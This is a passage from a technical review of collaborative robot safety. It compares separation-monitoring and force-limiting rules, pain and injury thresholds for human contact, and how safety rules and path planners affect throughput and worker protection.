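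All four arms exceeded the limit at the central position, even though the rule is meant to be conservative. The more refined mass estimate allowed the Franka arm to move faster and led to a worse violation. One likely reason is that the formula treats the arm as a mass moving without power, whereas real motors keep pushing until the controller reacts. Kirschner and colleagues list the arm's contact sensitivity and braking distance among the factors a good model would have to include.

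For the back, a heavier and softer target, the formula mostly predicted more force than the device measured. The error therefore has no consistent direction. The formula is good for comparing designs and choosing a first test speed, but the approved speed has to come from force measurements in the finished cell.

Some engineers avoid the calculation by running the robot at no more than 0.25 m/s near people. Thumm and colleagues say the 2024 draft of Part 2 treats any contact in this reduced-speed mode as safe, but they object that heavy robots exceed the force limits even at that speed. The spring formula supports their objection. At 0.25 m/s, any arm with an effective mass above 4.2 kg would exert more than 140 N on a clamped hand, and any arm above 16.7 kg would exert more than 280 N. The example arm would exert 265 N. The real mass threshold may be lower. The TM5 is not a heavy robot,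 but its 427 N at 0.28 m/s would scale to about 380 N at 0.25 m/s.

### Contact area and sharp tools

A force limit protects a person only if the force spreads over enough skin, so the specification also limits pressure. Zanella and colleagues note that, for a given pressure limit, the permitted speed rises in proportion to the contact area. This holds only while pressure is the tighter limit. With an illustrative pressure limit of 200 N/cm², a gripper edge touching 0.25 cm² of a clamped hand would reach the limit at 50 N, which cuts the example arm's permitted speed from 0.13 to 0.05 m/s. Rounding the edge raises the permitted speed until the contact area reaches 0.7 cm². Beyond that, the 140 N force limit applies, so a larger area doesn't raise the speed further.

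Pressure is hard to define at a point or a cutting edge. The standards advise integrators to avoid such shapes, but cells that drive screws or handle circuit boards need them. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped weights fitted with a wedge, a pointed corner and a 1.5 mm sheet onto pig dew claws and chicken drumsticks that could not recoil. The corner cut pig skin at about 500 N on average, with a spread of nearly 400 N, so some cuts occurred at forces the specification permits for blunt contact. Chicken skin gave way at 78 to 94 N on average, depending on the shape, well below even the 140 N limit for lasting contact.

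Neither chicken nor pig is a good copy of a human hand. The skin on the back of the hand is about 2.3 mm thick, compared with 0.6 to 1.5 mm for chicken and 1 to 6 mm for pig, and heat treatment at slaughter toughens pig skin. The researchers also repeated each combination of mass and speed only three times. Even so, the pig results would have to be wrong by a large margin for the blunt limits to be safe for a pointed tool. The findings do not weaken the case for those limits in blunt contact, the only kind within the specification's stated scope.

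Thumm and colleagues turned the pig results into energy limits. For a clamped hand, they allow 0.49 J from a blunt surface and 0.02 J from a pointed corner. With a moving mass of 15 kg, these limits correspond to 0.26 m/s for the blunt surface and 0.05 m/s for the corner. At those speeds, the last 10 cm of an approach would take about 2 s with a pointed tool, compared with 0.4 s with a blunt one.

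Even with sharp shapes, free contact causes injury less readily than clamped contact. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, swung the same three shapes into pig feet mounted on a second pendulum, which could recoil. Across 720 impacts, the masses and speeds that caused injury were more than twice as high as in the clamped tests. At speeds up to 0.5 m/s, the wedge and the sheet cut no skin. The corner cut none when the struck pendulum had an effective mass of 2.6 kg, but cut 17% of the samples when it had 6.4 kg. At speeds up to 1 m/s, the corner cut 25% of the samples on the lighter pendulum and 32% on the heavier one. The heaviest simulated robot in these tests had an effective mass of 9 kg. The example arm's limit of 1.35 m/s near a free hand therefore applies only to blunt contact. At that speed, an exposed corner on the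 gripper would probably cut the skin.

### What pain onset measures, and in whom

KAN (2014) asked when an injury is so minor that its consequences are negligible, which is the question behind all these limits. Pain onset is a practical answer because researchers can measure it on living volunteers and stop as soon as it hurts, but it is an indirect one. Kirschner and colleagues object that a risk assessment has to rate the severity of harm, and that a pain threshold doesn't measure injury. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019), a study of 90 Korean men, states its assumption that pain begins before mild injury does. This is plausible for a blunt push but much less so for a blade, which can cut before the force is high.

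A threshold for a single press also does not limit how often an arm may touch the same worker in a shift. If a faster cycle doubles the number of light contacts, the worker can be worse off even though each contact stays within the limit.

The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults. The review *Current Concept of Quantitative Sensory Testing and Pressure Pain Threshold* reports that pressure-pain thresholds vary with sex, age, ethnicity, anxiety and physical activity, and tend to be lower in people who score higher on pain questionnaires. A worker with a sore neck or shoulder may therefore feel pain well below the published limit. Because the permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, the arm must move 30% slower for someone whose threshold is 30% lower.

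The calculated speed also depends on the pain cut-off chosen. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, calculated the third quartile of their volunteers' pain-onset thresholds at 29 sites. A limit set at that level would allow contact that hurts three-quarters of the people it was meant to protect. They also measured the most pain each volunteer could bear, but this is a much looser standard and should not replace pain onset in a speed calculation.

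The brief-contact limits have weaker support than those for slow pressing. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call most of the specification's limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature. Researchers at the Fraunhofer IFF institute have since tested impacts directly in a project for DGUV. They struck volunteers with a pendulum, raising the energy until the volunteers felt slight pain, and combined the results with an earlier study to obtain values for 21 body parts.

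The specification's limits are still a reasonable baseline for blunt contact. Thumm and colleagues judge that experiments on blunt clamping broadly support them, although the results vary widely. The main alternative is to base limits on injury, but Zanella and colleagues note that injury data come mostly from cadavers, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions, which provide little information about bruises and other mild harm. A limit based on the onset of pain is likely to be lower than one based on injury, and it gives every integrator the same starting point. An integrator who knows that a worker is frail or already in pain has good reason to set a lower limit.

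### Gentler contact and gains on paper

Some changes allow a higher speed because they reduce the force of a collision. The table applies the spring formula to three changes in the example cell, one of which lowers the allowed speed.

| Change | Free hand | Clamped hand, held longer | Free chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| Effective mass of 7.5 kg instead of 15 | 1.37 m/s | 0.19 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
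| Effective mass of 30 kg | 1.33 m/s | 0.09 m/s | 0.43 m/s |
| Pad with a stiffness of 25 N/mm | 2.69 m/s | 0.26 m/s | 0.76 m/s |

Halving the arm's mass barely raises the safe contact speed for a free hand, because the hand is so light that either arm pushes it aside. It raises the speed more when the body part is heavy or trapped. A buyer who pays for a lighter arm will therefore gain little speed in a cell where only free hands are exposed.

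Padding raises the safe contact speed for every body part. The pad and the flesh act as two springs in series. For the hand, this pad reduces the combined stiffness to a quarter of the hand's own stiffness, which doubles the safe speed. The pad must be thick enough to compress by 5.6 mm, as it does at 140 N. If it runs out of travel sooner, the rest of the impact is as hard as with bare metal.

Changing an arm's posture can reduce its effective mass as much as switching to a lighter arm, without new hardware. This applies particularly to arms with seven joints, which can often bend differently while holding the tool in the same place. In their study of clamped contact with edged tools, Kirschner and colleagues searched for a posture with low effective mass and found one with 1.5 kg at the tip of a screwdriver. They then drove the screwdriver into clamped pig claws at 0.1 m/s. It struck bone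 16 times, leaving eight imprints and no cuts. An arm with an effective mass of 15 kg would have to move at 0.03 m/s to hit with the same energy.

Removing the place where a hand could get caught raises the safe speed the most. If the engineer moves the fixture so that a hand always has room to escape, the hand's limit rises from 0.13 to 1.35 m/s. The robot is then restricted by the body part with the next lowest limit, which is 0.54 m/s if the robot arm can reach the worker's chest.

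Other changes raise the calculated speed limit without making contact gentler. The engineer might enter a larger contact area than the tool has, leave the chest out of the assessment because the worker seldom leans in, or reclassify a clamped contact as free. A force test at the old speed would give the same reading before and after such a change, whereas a pad or a lighter gripper would lower it. At the new, higher speed, any contact would be harder, so the change encroaches on the worker.

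Reducing the arm's mass by software is harder to classify. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, and they use the lower mass in the speed formula. They report higher speeds within the limits, but only in simulation. On a real arm, the controller would have to sense the contact and respond within the few milliseconds before the force peaks. Until then, the worker would feel the arm's full mass. Measuring impact forces with the controller on and off would show how much of the reduction occurs in a real collision.

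## Comparing safety rules by the throughput they leave

The distance and contact formulas give how fast an arm may move in a given situation. Output over a shift also depends on how often the worker is near the arm and how close they come, so safety rules can be compared fairly only if they are all applied to the same human movements. Thumm and colleagues compared seven rules this way. The strictest let the robot complete about 7% of the motion it would have made without a safety rule, and the least restrictive about 93%.

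### Seven rules applied to the same movements

Six people each did five three-minute jobs in the workspace of a Schunk arm: stacking blocks, building a tower, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling two robot modules. The arm stood still while a motion-capture system recorded the people. The researchers then simulated the arm moving between two pick positions on the table, replayed each recording beside it, and measured how much of its path it completed under each safety rule. Efficiency is that amount as a percentage of what the arm completed with no safety rule.

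| Rule | How the arm behaves | Mean efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stop zone | Stops when any body part is within 1.17 m of its base | 6.8% | 10.7 |
| Constant speed cap | Never exceeds 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 8.5 |
| Continuous SSM | Stops at the last moment that still avoids contact | 59.2% | 19.7 |
| Reduced-speed zone | Slows to 0.25 m/s when any body part is within 0.73 m of its base | 64.5% | 13.8 |
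| Energy limit, every contact treated as clamped | Slows until contact would be permissible | 82.3% | 13.1 |
| Posture-dependent mass | Same aim, but treats the person as standing still | 83.4% | 3.4 |
| Energy limit with contact classification | Applies the clamped limit only where clamping is possible | 92.6% | 6.3 |

These figures are for a blunt tool and hardly changed with a sharp one, except for the rule based on posture-dependent mass, whose figure fell to 80.4%. The 30 trials reflect the habits of only six people, but most of the differences are too large for that to matter much.

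If the example cell's 1.4 s move lost time in the same proportions, it would take about 21 s under the fixed stop zone, 2.4 s under continuous SSM and 1.5 s with contact classification. Raising the arm's top speed would save 0.01 s. An engineer who needs more output therefore has a strong reason to look at the safety rule first.

The proportions will not be exactly the same for every robot, partly because the output lost to a speed cap depends on how fast the arm would otherwise run. The example arm is quick, so a cap of 0.25 m/s would lengthen its move to 4.9 s and leave 29% of the output it would have without protection. Efficiency also measures only the robot, so if the worker is slower, a less restrictive rule may add no finished parts.

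The participants also worked in the robot's space throughout, which is the worst case for a stop zone. If a worker were instead near the arm for a fifth of the shift and the arm ran at full speed for the rest, the fixed zone would leave about 81% of full output, continuous SSM 92% and contact classification 99%. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* reports a loss similar to the fixed zone's, from a rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table. The rule added 23% to production time, which corresponds to 81% of full output.

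*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* cites a survey of German integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, naming ISO/TS 15066 most often. But the two companies that tested the paper's method were reluctant to modify a safety concept that had passed acceptance testing, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In the same survey, only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a working cell using recorded data. Firms probably push hardest against the safety rules while designing a cell. Later, they may turn to the task program, which is easier to edit.

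### Deciding whether a contact could trap someone

Contact classification did best because it reserves the lowest speeds for places where a body part could get caught. Before each small step of motion, the software calculates everywhere the robot's links and the person's body parts could reach before the arm stops. It assumes any body part can move at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction. If the two regions do not overlap, contact is impossible and the arm keeps its speed. If they overlap, the software treats the contact as clamped only when three conditions hold.

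- The body part could also be touching a fixed surface, such as the table, or a second link of the arm.
- The gap between the link and that surface could become small enough to hold the body part. The software uses body dimensions that only 5% of people exceed.
- Some point on the link could be moving towards the surface. Checking only the nearest point would not be enough, because one end of a turning link can close in while the other moves away.

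If two hands could be touching, the software adds their thicknesses and treats them as one body part. The whole calculation takes about 0.4 ms. In the trials, most contacts counted as free, so the arm could cross the table quickly and slow down mainly when it descended toward a pick position near a hand.

Classifying contact as free or clamped matters most for sharp tools. For a pointed corner striking a hand, the method allows 0.375 J in free contact, about 19 times the 0.02 J it allows in clamped contact. For a blunt surface it allows 0.49 J in both cases, so the published limits do not explain why efficiency with a blunt tool rose from 82.3% to 92.6% when classification was switched on.

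The method also allows a wedge to strike a free hand with 2.0 J, four times the limit for a blunt surface. The blunt limits come from the ISO standard, which bases them on pain, while the free-contact limits for sharp shapes are based on skin damage in pig tissue. A permitted blow from a wedge could therefore hurt a worker more than a permitted blow from a flat plate.

The guarantee holds only if the system measures the person's pose to within a fixed error and delay. A motion-capture system did this in the laboratory, but a plant would need safety-rated scanners or cameras that did the same. The guarantee assumes that people neither walk nor move their hands faster than 1.6 m/s, although the current edition of ISO 13855 gives 2.0 m/s for arm movements. It also assumes that the person does not push into a painful contact.

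The software also needs a model of every surface that could trap someone. If someone left a trolley beside the arm and it wasn't in the model, the software would treat a hand between the two as free to move and could permit 19 times the safe energy from a pointed corner. Whoever runs the cell would have to control what people leave in it, or scan for new objects.

The researchers also ran two of the rules on the real arm while a user did the same jobs beside it. The arm achieved 93.7% of its unprotected performance with contact classification, against 55.9% with continuous SSM. When it crossed near the user, it stopped or slowed heavily under SSM but barely slowed under classification. These results are close to the simulated ones, so recording people beside a stationary arm seems to have made little difference to the robot output. The results don't show how the user felt beside an arm that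 hardly slowed down and whose limit was set for a pointed tool.

### Force and pendulum checks

To check clamped contact, Thumm and colleagues drove the arm into a certified force-measuring device. They tested each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts five times, and none of the 100 impacts exceeded its limit. The researchers entered the position of the body part by hand, so the test shows that the arm slowed enough when given the person's position, but not whether the sensors would have detected the person.

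For free contact, the arm struck a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg, and the researchers calculated the energy from how high it swung. In all 145 impacts the pendulum received less energy than the limit they had set. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the robot's own energy was also below the limit, because a struck object usually receives only part of the energy of whatever hits it. The arm's effective mass was 4.3 kg, so even a perfectly elastic collision would pass only 66% of the arm's energy to the lightest pendulum. The arm could therefore have exceeded the limit by half while the pendulum's energy stayed below it.

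The pendulum test is still useful because it measures what a struck arm or hand would receive, which matters more for injury than the energy the robot keeps. But it can't confirm that the controller stayed within its limit. One way to check that is to measure the robot arm's speed just before impact and multiply it by a separately measured effective mass.

### Combining distance and contact limits

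Combining SSM and PFL, as many integrators already do, is a simpler way to permit contact. In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) tested an early version on a KUKA arm, using a depth camera to locate the worker's head, arms and torso. The arm ran at up to 1 m/s, or at 0.42 m/s when someone was close. They timed 20 repetitions of a pick-and-place task under five arrangements. The fastest arrangement slowed the arm for any nearby body part and stopped it only for the head.

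In the example cell, the combined rule saves time because the arm only has to slow to 0.54 m/s before contact, the limit for a free chest, instead of stopping. It can run at full speed until the gap falls to 1.72 m, whereas under SSM alone it would have to begin slowing at 2.13 m. The saving is larger at close range. With the worker 0.7 m away throughout the move, SSM would limit the arm to 0.25 m/s and the move would take 4.9 s. Under the combined rule, the arm could move at 0.54 m/s and finish in 2.5 s, provided that it could neither reach the worker's head nor trap a hand.

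Svarny and colleagues checked their slower speed against contact with a chest that is free to move, which they treated as the worst case. That speed is too high for a hand trapped against the table. By the spring formula, their arm at 0.42 m/s would press the hand with about 400 N, which exceeds the 280 N limit for even brief contact. Their fastest arrangement no longer stopped for hands, so it would lose part of its advantage in a cell where a hand could get caught.

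The Thumm comparison also uses distances from Svarny and colleagues, but with less margin. Svarny and colleagues calculated that their arm needed 1.17 m to stop from full speed and 0.73 m to slow to 0.42 m/s. When they measured from the robot's base, they added the arm's reach of 0.8 m, plus 0.60 m for stopping from the lower speed where it applied. Thumm and colleagues measured 1.17 m and 0.73 m from the base without these additions. An arm with a reach of 0.8 m, moving at full speed, could hit someone standing outside the 0.73 m zone. The 64.5% for the reduced-speed zone is therefore too favourable, and a fixed stop zone of the proper size would have left less than the 6.8% reported.

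Force-limited robots lose more time after contact, because they usually stop at even a light touch. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, covered a UR10e with touch-sensitive skin and let it keep moving when the estimated force was within the limit. The software estimated the force from the speed and effective mass of the link that made contact. At 0.6 m/s, a task with several planned collisions took 8 s instead of 14.5 s, and the arm stopped four times instead of eight. Each stop lasted at least a second, so the avoided stops account for most of the time saved.

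The robot hit hanging buckets of stones, each about as heavy as a human arm, and a force gauge fixed to the table. On the gauge, impacts at 0.4 m/s averaged 98 N through a foam pad. Rustler and colleagues estimate an average of 117 N without the pad, with a standard deviation of 53 N. They consider the method safe because the method's estimate for these impacts, 175 N, was higher than both the real forces and the limit of 140 N. An overestimate makes the arm stop more readily, but the decision to stop or continue comes after the collision has begun, so it cannot soften the first blow. If the real forces without the pad were normally distributed, about a third of the impacts would exceed 140 N. A cell using this method would need to keep nearly all its impacts under the limit, so the arm would have to move more slowly near the table and would save less time.

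### Predicting the smallest gap

Parma and colleagues found another way to get more motion out of a shared cell. They still aimed to avoid contact, but changed how the robot reacts to an approaching person. Standard SSM keeps the arm on its path and slows it down, assuming the person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. Parma's filter instead uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest gap that would occur if the arm braked now. The robot may also leave its path to keep that gap above 0.25 m.

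The simulations compared three controllers on a UR10e doing a continuous pick-and-place task for 15,000 s, with the same recorded human movements nearby. The first controller used standard SSM. The second used the predictive filter and let the robot leave its path freely. The third used the same filter but let the robot deviate only within set bounds, and slowed it down when that was not enough.

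| Controller | Laps | Time per lap | Waypoints reached | Mean path error | Mean speed scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSM, fixed path | 41 | 366 s | 100% | no deviation allowed | 0.15 |
| Predictive filter, free to leave the path | 994 | 15 s | 62.9% | 3.8 cm | not used |
| Predictive filter, bounded deviation | 789 | 19 s | 92.9% | 1.4 cm | 0.81 |

The unbounded controller completed the most laps but was probably not the most productive, because it missed more than a third of the waypoints and each miss may have been a missed pick. Multiplying laps by the share of waypoints reached gives the equivalent of 625 complete laps for the unbounded controller and 733 for the bounded one. The unbounded controller's evasive movements also took the robot into the worker's space, which is encroachment even if the predicted gap stayed large enough. On the real arm, the bounded controller's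 mean path error was 1.1 cm, about half that of the unbounded one.

The figure of 41 laps needs some caution, because the bounded controller finished 19 times as many laps as standard SSM with a mean speed scaling only 5.4 times as high. The two ratios are inconsistent unless the paper averaged the scaling in some way other than over time. The new controllers also differ from standard SSM in two ways, since they both predict the person's motion and leave the path. A robot that cannot leave its path has to wait for anyone standing in the way, however good its predictions are. Testing the predictive filter on a fixed path would show how much of the gain comes from prediction.

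One parameter, γ, sets how boldly the arm approaches the minimum gap. If *h* is the predicted smallest gap minus the 0.25 m minimum, the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh

With γ at 9.65 per second, as in the experiments, a margin of 10 cm above the minimum distance may shrink at up to 0.97 m/s. With γ at 2, the limit would be 0.2 m/s, so the arm would brake earlier. Neither value would let the arm cross the minimum if predictions were perfect and braking unlimited. In practice, a high γ leaves less time to correct a mistake, and the real arm sometimes reversed too late.

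Optuna, an automatic search program, chose the controller's parameters, including the value 9.65, to maximise speed scaling while minimising path error and safety violations. Depending on how these goals were weighted, a faster setting with a few more violations could have scored better than a more cautious one. The paper's comparison does not count violations for any of the three controllers, so readers cannot check whether this happened. It would be safer to discard every setting that breaks the minimum gap and then choose the fastest of the rest.

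### Three sources of extra output

A less restrictive rule can save time by using more information about the person, permitting contact, or accepting a smaller safety margin. Results from Thumm and colleagues roughly separate the first two. Replacing the fixed stop zone with continuous SSM raised efficiency by 52 percentage points without permitting any contact, mainly because the system tracked where each body part was. Permitting contact under the clamped limits added another 23 points. Distinguishing free from clamped contact added 10 more, through both better information about the situation and permission for harder contact.

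Better knowledge thus accounted for most of the improvement, at least for people who worked beside the robot all the time. Gains in working plants are likely to be smaller. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* contrasts its own 9% gain with a laboratory controller that cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with static zones. The laboratory controller recalculated its zones continuously and had near-perfect information about the person, whereas the plants only changed the size of their fixed fields.

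The smaller margins are harder to see because they are often part of an assumption. The rule based on posture-dependent mass reached 83.4%, but it assumes that the person stands still. The predictive filter replaces an assumed approach at 1.6 m/s with the person's current motion, so it uses better information but protects less against a sudden step. Halving the assumed human speed raised the example arm's permitted speed more than any other change, and it requires no new information.

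An assessor can tell these sources of throughput gain apart by working through the same bad case before and after the change, such as a worker who steps forward at 1.6 m/s or leaves a hand beside the fixture. If the gain comes from better knowledge, the arm still stops in time. If it comes from permitting contact, the arm touches the worker but stays within the force limit. If it comes from a smaller margin, the arm arrives too fast or the gap is too small. All three changes can be encroachment, because each can make the robot move faster or closer to the worker, but only the last removes protection that the old rule provided in that case.

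### Needless stops and defeated safeguards

Supporters of less restrictive rules argue that a stop protects nobody when the person was never going to reach the arm, and that frequent stops tempt workers to disable the safeguard. Both problems can arise when a fixed zone halts the robot for every passer-by. But a stop often looks needless only afterwards, because a simple scanner cannot detect whether someone entering the zone will walk past or reach for a part. A system that tracks people can rule out contact in more of these cases, so the argument is strongest when the throughput gains come from better information about people's movements.

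There is good evidence that people defeat safeguards that get in their way. In a survey reported in DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 people, mostly safety professionals, estimated between 2020 and 2022 that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on the rest. This was usually because the safeguard slowed, impeded or prevented a task. An earlier report summarised by DGUV put the share at 37% or more. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news summary from a French occupational-risk body, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to the practice.

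These are estimates for machines in general, not counts for robot cells, and some details of the survey weaken the comparison. Only 14.9% of respondents said that people often or permanently defeated devices such as light barriers and pressure mats, which are the closest to the sensors around a shared robot, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. DGUV explains that people find light barriers and mats less of a hindrance. Defeat was also most common during troubleshooting, setting up and repair. A rule that allows faster normal production would do little about that, though a safe operating mode for clearing jams might do more.

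About half the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated. Where managers tolerated this, an estimated 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. In a shared cell, the person responsible for output may have the strongest motive to weaken a safeguard, and can do so by changing a setting rather than covering a sensor.

KANBrief (2012), the newsletter of the German commission KAN, calls it foreseeable that people will defeat protective devices that obstruct a machine's operation, and notes that EU law requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse. This is a good reason to replace a crude stop zone with better sensing or a layout that keeps passers-by out, but not to lower the assumed human speed or shrink the allowance, because the worker would lose the same protection as if the safeguard had been defeated.

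## Planning path, speed and task order to save time

Without changing the safety rule, an engineer can shorten the cycle by changing the robot's path, its speed along that path or the order of its tasks. Planning software makes these choices by minimising an objective, usually time. How close the robot comes to the worker depends largely on whether that objective includes the slowdowns the safety system will impose.

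### Why the fastest plan leaves no margin

Suppose the example arm approaches the worker at 1.0 m/s when the gap is 1.6 m, where SSM permits 1.10 m/s. A cautious programmer might leave the speed as it is, but a planner that minimises time will raise it to 1.10 m/s, because this shortens the move and breaks no rule. The same reasoning applies all along the path, so in the fastest plan the arm is always at some limit, whether that is a motor's top speed, its maximum acceleration or the speed the safety rule allows.

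A planner that minimises time keeps spare margin only where reducing it would save no time. The example arm can run at full speed once the gap reaches 2.13 m, so the planner would give up any distance beyond that for a slightly shorter path. If it minimises the robot's own time, it will even speed up an arm that then has to wait for the worker.

*Time-Optimal Path Tracking with ISO Safety Guarantees* (Fujii and Pham, 2023) turns this into an exact method for an arm on a fixed path. It requires the arm to be at rest by the time anyone could touch it. Before the move, the software divides the path into several hundred points. For each possible stopping point, it calculates how fast the arm could be going at every earlier point and still stop there within its joint limits, and how long the trip would take. During the move, the software repeats three steps every few milliseconds.

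- For each point ahead, it takes the distance from the nearest person to where the arm would be and divides it by the person's assumed top speed. This gives the earliest moment at which the person could touch the arm there.
- It finds the farthest point at which the arm could stop in time, having passed every point on the way before anyone could reach it.
- It drives the arm towards that stopping point as fast as the joint limits allow.

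The paper proves that any faster motion would be unsafe, meaning that some human movement would end in contact with a moving arm. The proof uses the fact that an arm able to stop by a near point can also stop by a farther one. Any faster command would either exceed a joint limit or leave the arm unable to stop in time.

An optimal controller of this kind leaves no margin for errors in its inputs. If the person moves faster than assumed, or the brakes engage late, the arm may still be moving when it touches them. Fujii and Pham's formula includes a protective distance that could cover such errors, but they set it to zero in their tests. In the example cell, the reaction time and the uncertainty allowance account for 0.64 m of the 1.48 m gap needed at 1.0 m/s. Anyone who wants that margin has to enter it as a limit, because the optimisation will not otherwise leave it.

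The tests were all simulations. In the simplest, two cars drove towards a goal while a wall approached at 20 m/s. The car with an older controller slowed gradually and stopped well before the wall arrived. The car with the new controller braked as hard as it could and stopped almost exactly as the gap reached zero. It also reached the goal first. The older controller was a fairly cautious baseline, because it reserved a fixed 0.55 s for stopping when a car at its top speed of 20 m/s needed only 0.2 s. In another test, a six-joint arm moved among up to six obstacles travelling at 1.6 m/s and braked at its maximum rate when one came near.

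Fujii and Pham also report that when a person moves ahead of the arm along the same path, the arm repeatedly accelerates as soon as a few centimetres are free, then brakes. They suggest that following the person more smoothly would be preferable, even if it took longer. If a plant replaced a gently slowing controller with this one, the arm would move faster near the worker and brake later and harder. By the definition used here, that is encroachment, even though the path and the safety rule would be the same.

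### When a detour is faster

A planner that can choose the path can also take a longer route to reduce slowdowns. In the example cell, the direct route is 1.2 m long and passes 0.94 m from the worker, while a 1.5 m detour stays 1.48 m away. The table uses a constant speed and a constant distance from the worker for each route, and excludes the time spent accelerating and braking.

| What limits the speed | Direct route | Detour | Faster route |
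|---|---|---|---|
| Only the arm's top speed | 0.8 s at 1.5 m/s | 1.0 s at 1.5 m/s | Direct |
| SSM | 2.4 s at 0.5 m/s | 1.5 s at 1.0 m/s | Detour |
| Contact allowed at 1.0 m/s | 1.2 s at 1.0 m/s | 1.5 s at 1.0 m/s | Direct |

The detour is 25% longer, so it saves time only if the arm can travel more than 25% faster on it. SSM allows twice the speed there. A planner that ignored slowdowns would choose the direct route, with a predicted time of 0.8 s. The safety system would then limit the arm to 0.5 m/s, and the move would take 2.4 s. The direct route would be slower than the detour and bring the arm 54 cm closer to the worker.

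When contact is allowed at 1.0 m/s, the speed limit is the same on both routes, so the shorter one is faster. If the limit doesn't depend on distance, a planner saves no time by keeping the arm away from people. A limit of 1.0 m/s is generous because it is nearly twice the example arm's 0.54 m/s limit for a chest, although it is below the limit for a free hand.

A combination of SSM and PFL, like the one Svarny and colleagues tested, reduces the difference in time between the direct route and the detour. At a contact speed of 1.0 m/s, the direct route takes 0.97 s and the detour 1.00 s. At 0.54 m/s, the direct route takes 1.36 s and the detour 1.13 s. The direct route becomes the faster one at about 0.95 m/s. Raising the permitted contact speed above that point can therefore make the route closer to the worker the better choice, as well as making the arm faster near the worker.

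A low speed cap has a similar effect. If the programmer limits the arm to 0.45 m/s, SSM does not slow it on either route, and the direct route takes 2.7 s while the detour takes 3.3 s. The detour saves time only when the arm is allowed to exceed about 0.63 m/s.

Under SSM, the direct route takes 0.9 s longer than the detour when the worker is nearby and 0.2 s less when they are not. The detour is therefore faster on average if the worker is nearby for more than about 18% of the moves.

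### Planning a path around expected slowdowns

Faroni and colleagues built this comparison into a path planner. Many earlier planners combined path length with distance from the person, using weights that someone had to choose. Faroni and colleagues instead estimate how long each path will take once the safety system has slowed the arm. The software splits a path into short segments and adds up

expected time = Σ (time for the segment at full speed × slowdown factor)

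The slowdown factor is the speed at which the arm would approach the person divided by the speed the safety rule permits. If the arm would approach at 1.5 m/s on a segment where the limit is 0.5 m/s, the factor is 3. If the arm is already within the limit, the factor is 1. The permitted speed can come from the SSM formula or the PFL formula. When paths take equally long, a very small penalty on distance travelled favours the shortest one.

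The search method, Informed-RRT*, grows a tree of random arm postures from the starting position and keeps the fastest connections it finds. Once it has one complete path, it samples only postures that could be part of a faster one. The planner therefore compares many detours without anyone having to define them by hand.

Another version allows for uncertainty about where the person will be. It divides the workspace into small cubes, each with a probability that the person occupies it and a factor by which the arm slows if they do. Only the occupied cube with the largest factor matters, because the strictest limit sets the arm's speed. The software sorts the cubes from the largest factor to the smallest, multiplies each factor by the chance that its cube is occupied and all the cubes before it are empty, and adds the results. If a cube with a factor of 3 has a 30% chance of being occupied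 and every other cube has a factor of 1, the expected factor is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6.

This calculation treats the cubes as independent, although one body fills many of them. If ten neighbouring cubes each have a 30% chance of being occupied, the formula gives a 97% chance that at least one is occupied. If a single person covers either all ten or none, the true chance is 30%. The error overstates the expected slowdown near the person, so the planned path tends to be farther away than the one with the shortest expected time.

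Faroni and colleagues first tested the planner in simulation with a three-joint arm and 100 random moves, each repeated six times. The table gives path length and execution time relative to a planner that looked for the shortest path. The same safety system slowed the arm with both planners.

| Test | Path length | Execution time | Moves completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person still, allowance 0.2 m | 30% longer | 19% shorter | 98.5%, against 90.1% for shortest path |
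| Person still, allowance 0.5 m | 37% longer | 11% shorter | 82.9%, against 67.5% |
| Person's position changes, planner assumes it is fixed | 32% longer | 10% shorter | 86% |
| Person's position changes, planner uses probabilities | 39% longer | 11% shorter | 93% |
| 20 possible goals, person's position known | 87% longer | 51% shorter | 99% |

The arm saved time by taking longer paths, as in the example detour. It saved the most time when the planner had 20 possible goals, because the planner could often choose one that required no slowdown. Using probabilities hardly changed the time but helped the arm finish more of its moves when the person's position changed.

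In the test on a real robot, ten people assembled parts near a UR10e arm, mounted upside down, while it moved 16 objects into boxes. Each person worked once with each planner, in random order and without knowing which was running. The robot took 135 s on average with the slowdown-aware planner and 166 s with the shortest-path planner. With the slowdown-aware planner, it ran at 91.2% of its programmed speed instead of 78.8%, and its average distance from the person rose from 0.96 to 1.07 m. The people's times, 109 s and 115 s respectively, did not differ significantly. Since the robot finished last in both cases, its shorter time would also have shortened the shared cycle if both started together.

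These results are weaker evidence about detours than they seem. To save computing time, the real test used a simplified objective that added path length to the slowdown expected at the goal and ignored slowdowns along the way. The gain therefore came from choosing which object to pick and where to put it, and much of it was due to task order. The average distance also doesn't show how close the arm came at its nearest, since a robot can stay farther away most of the time and still make one closer pass.

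### Replanning when the worker moves

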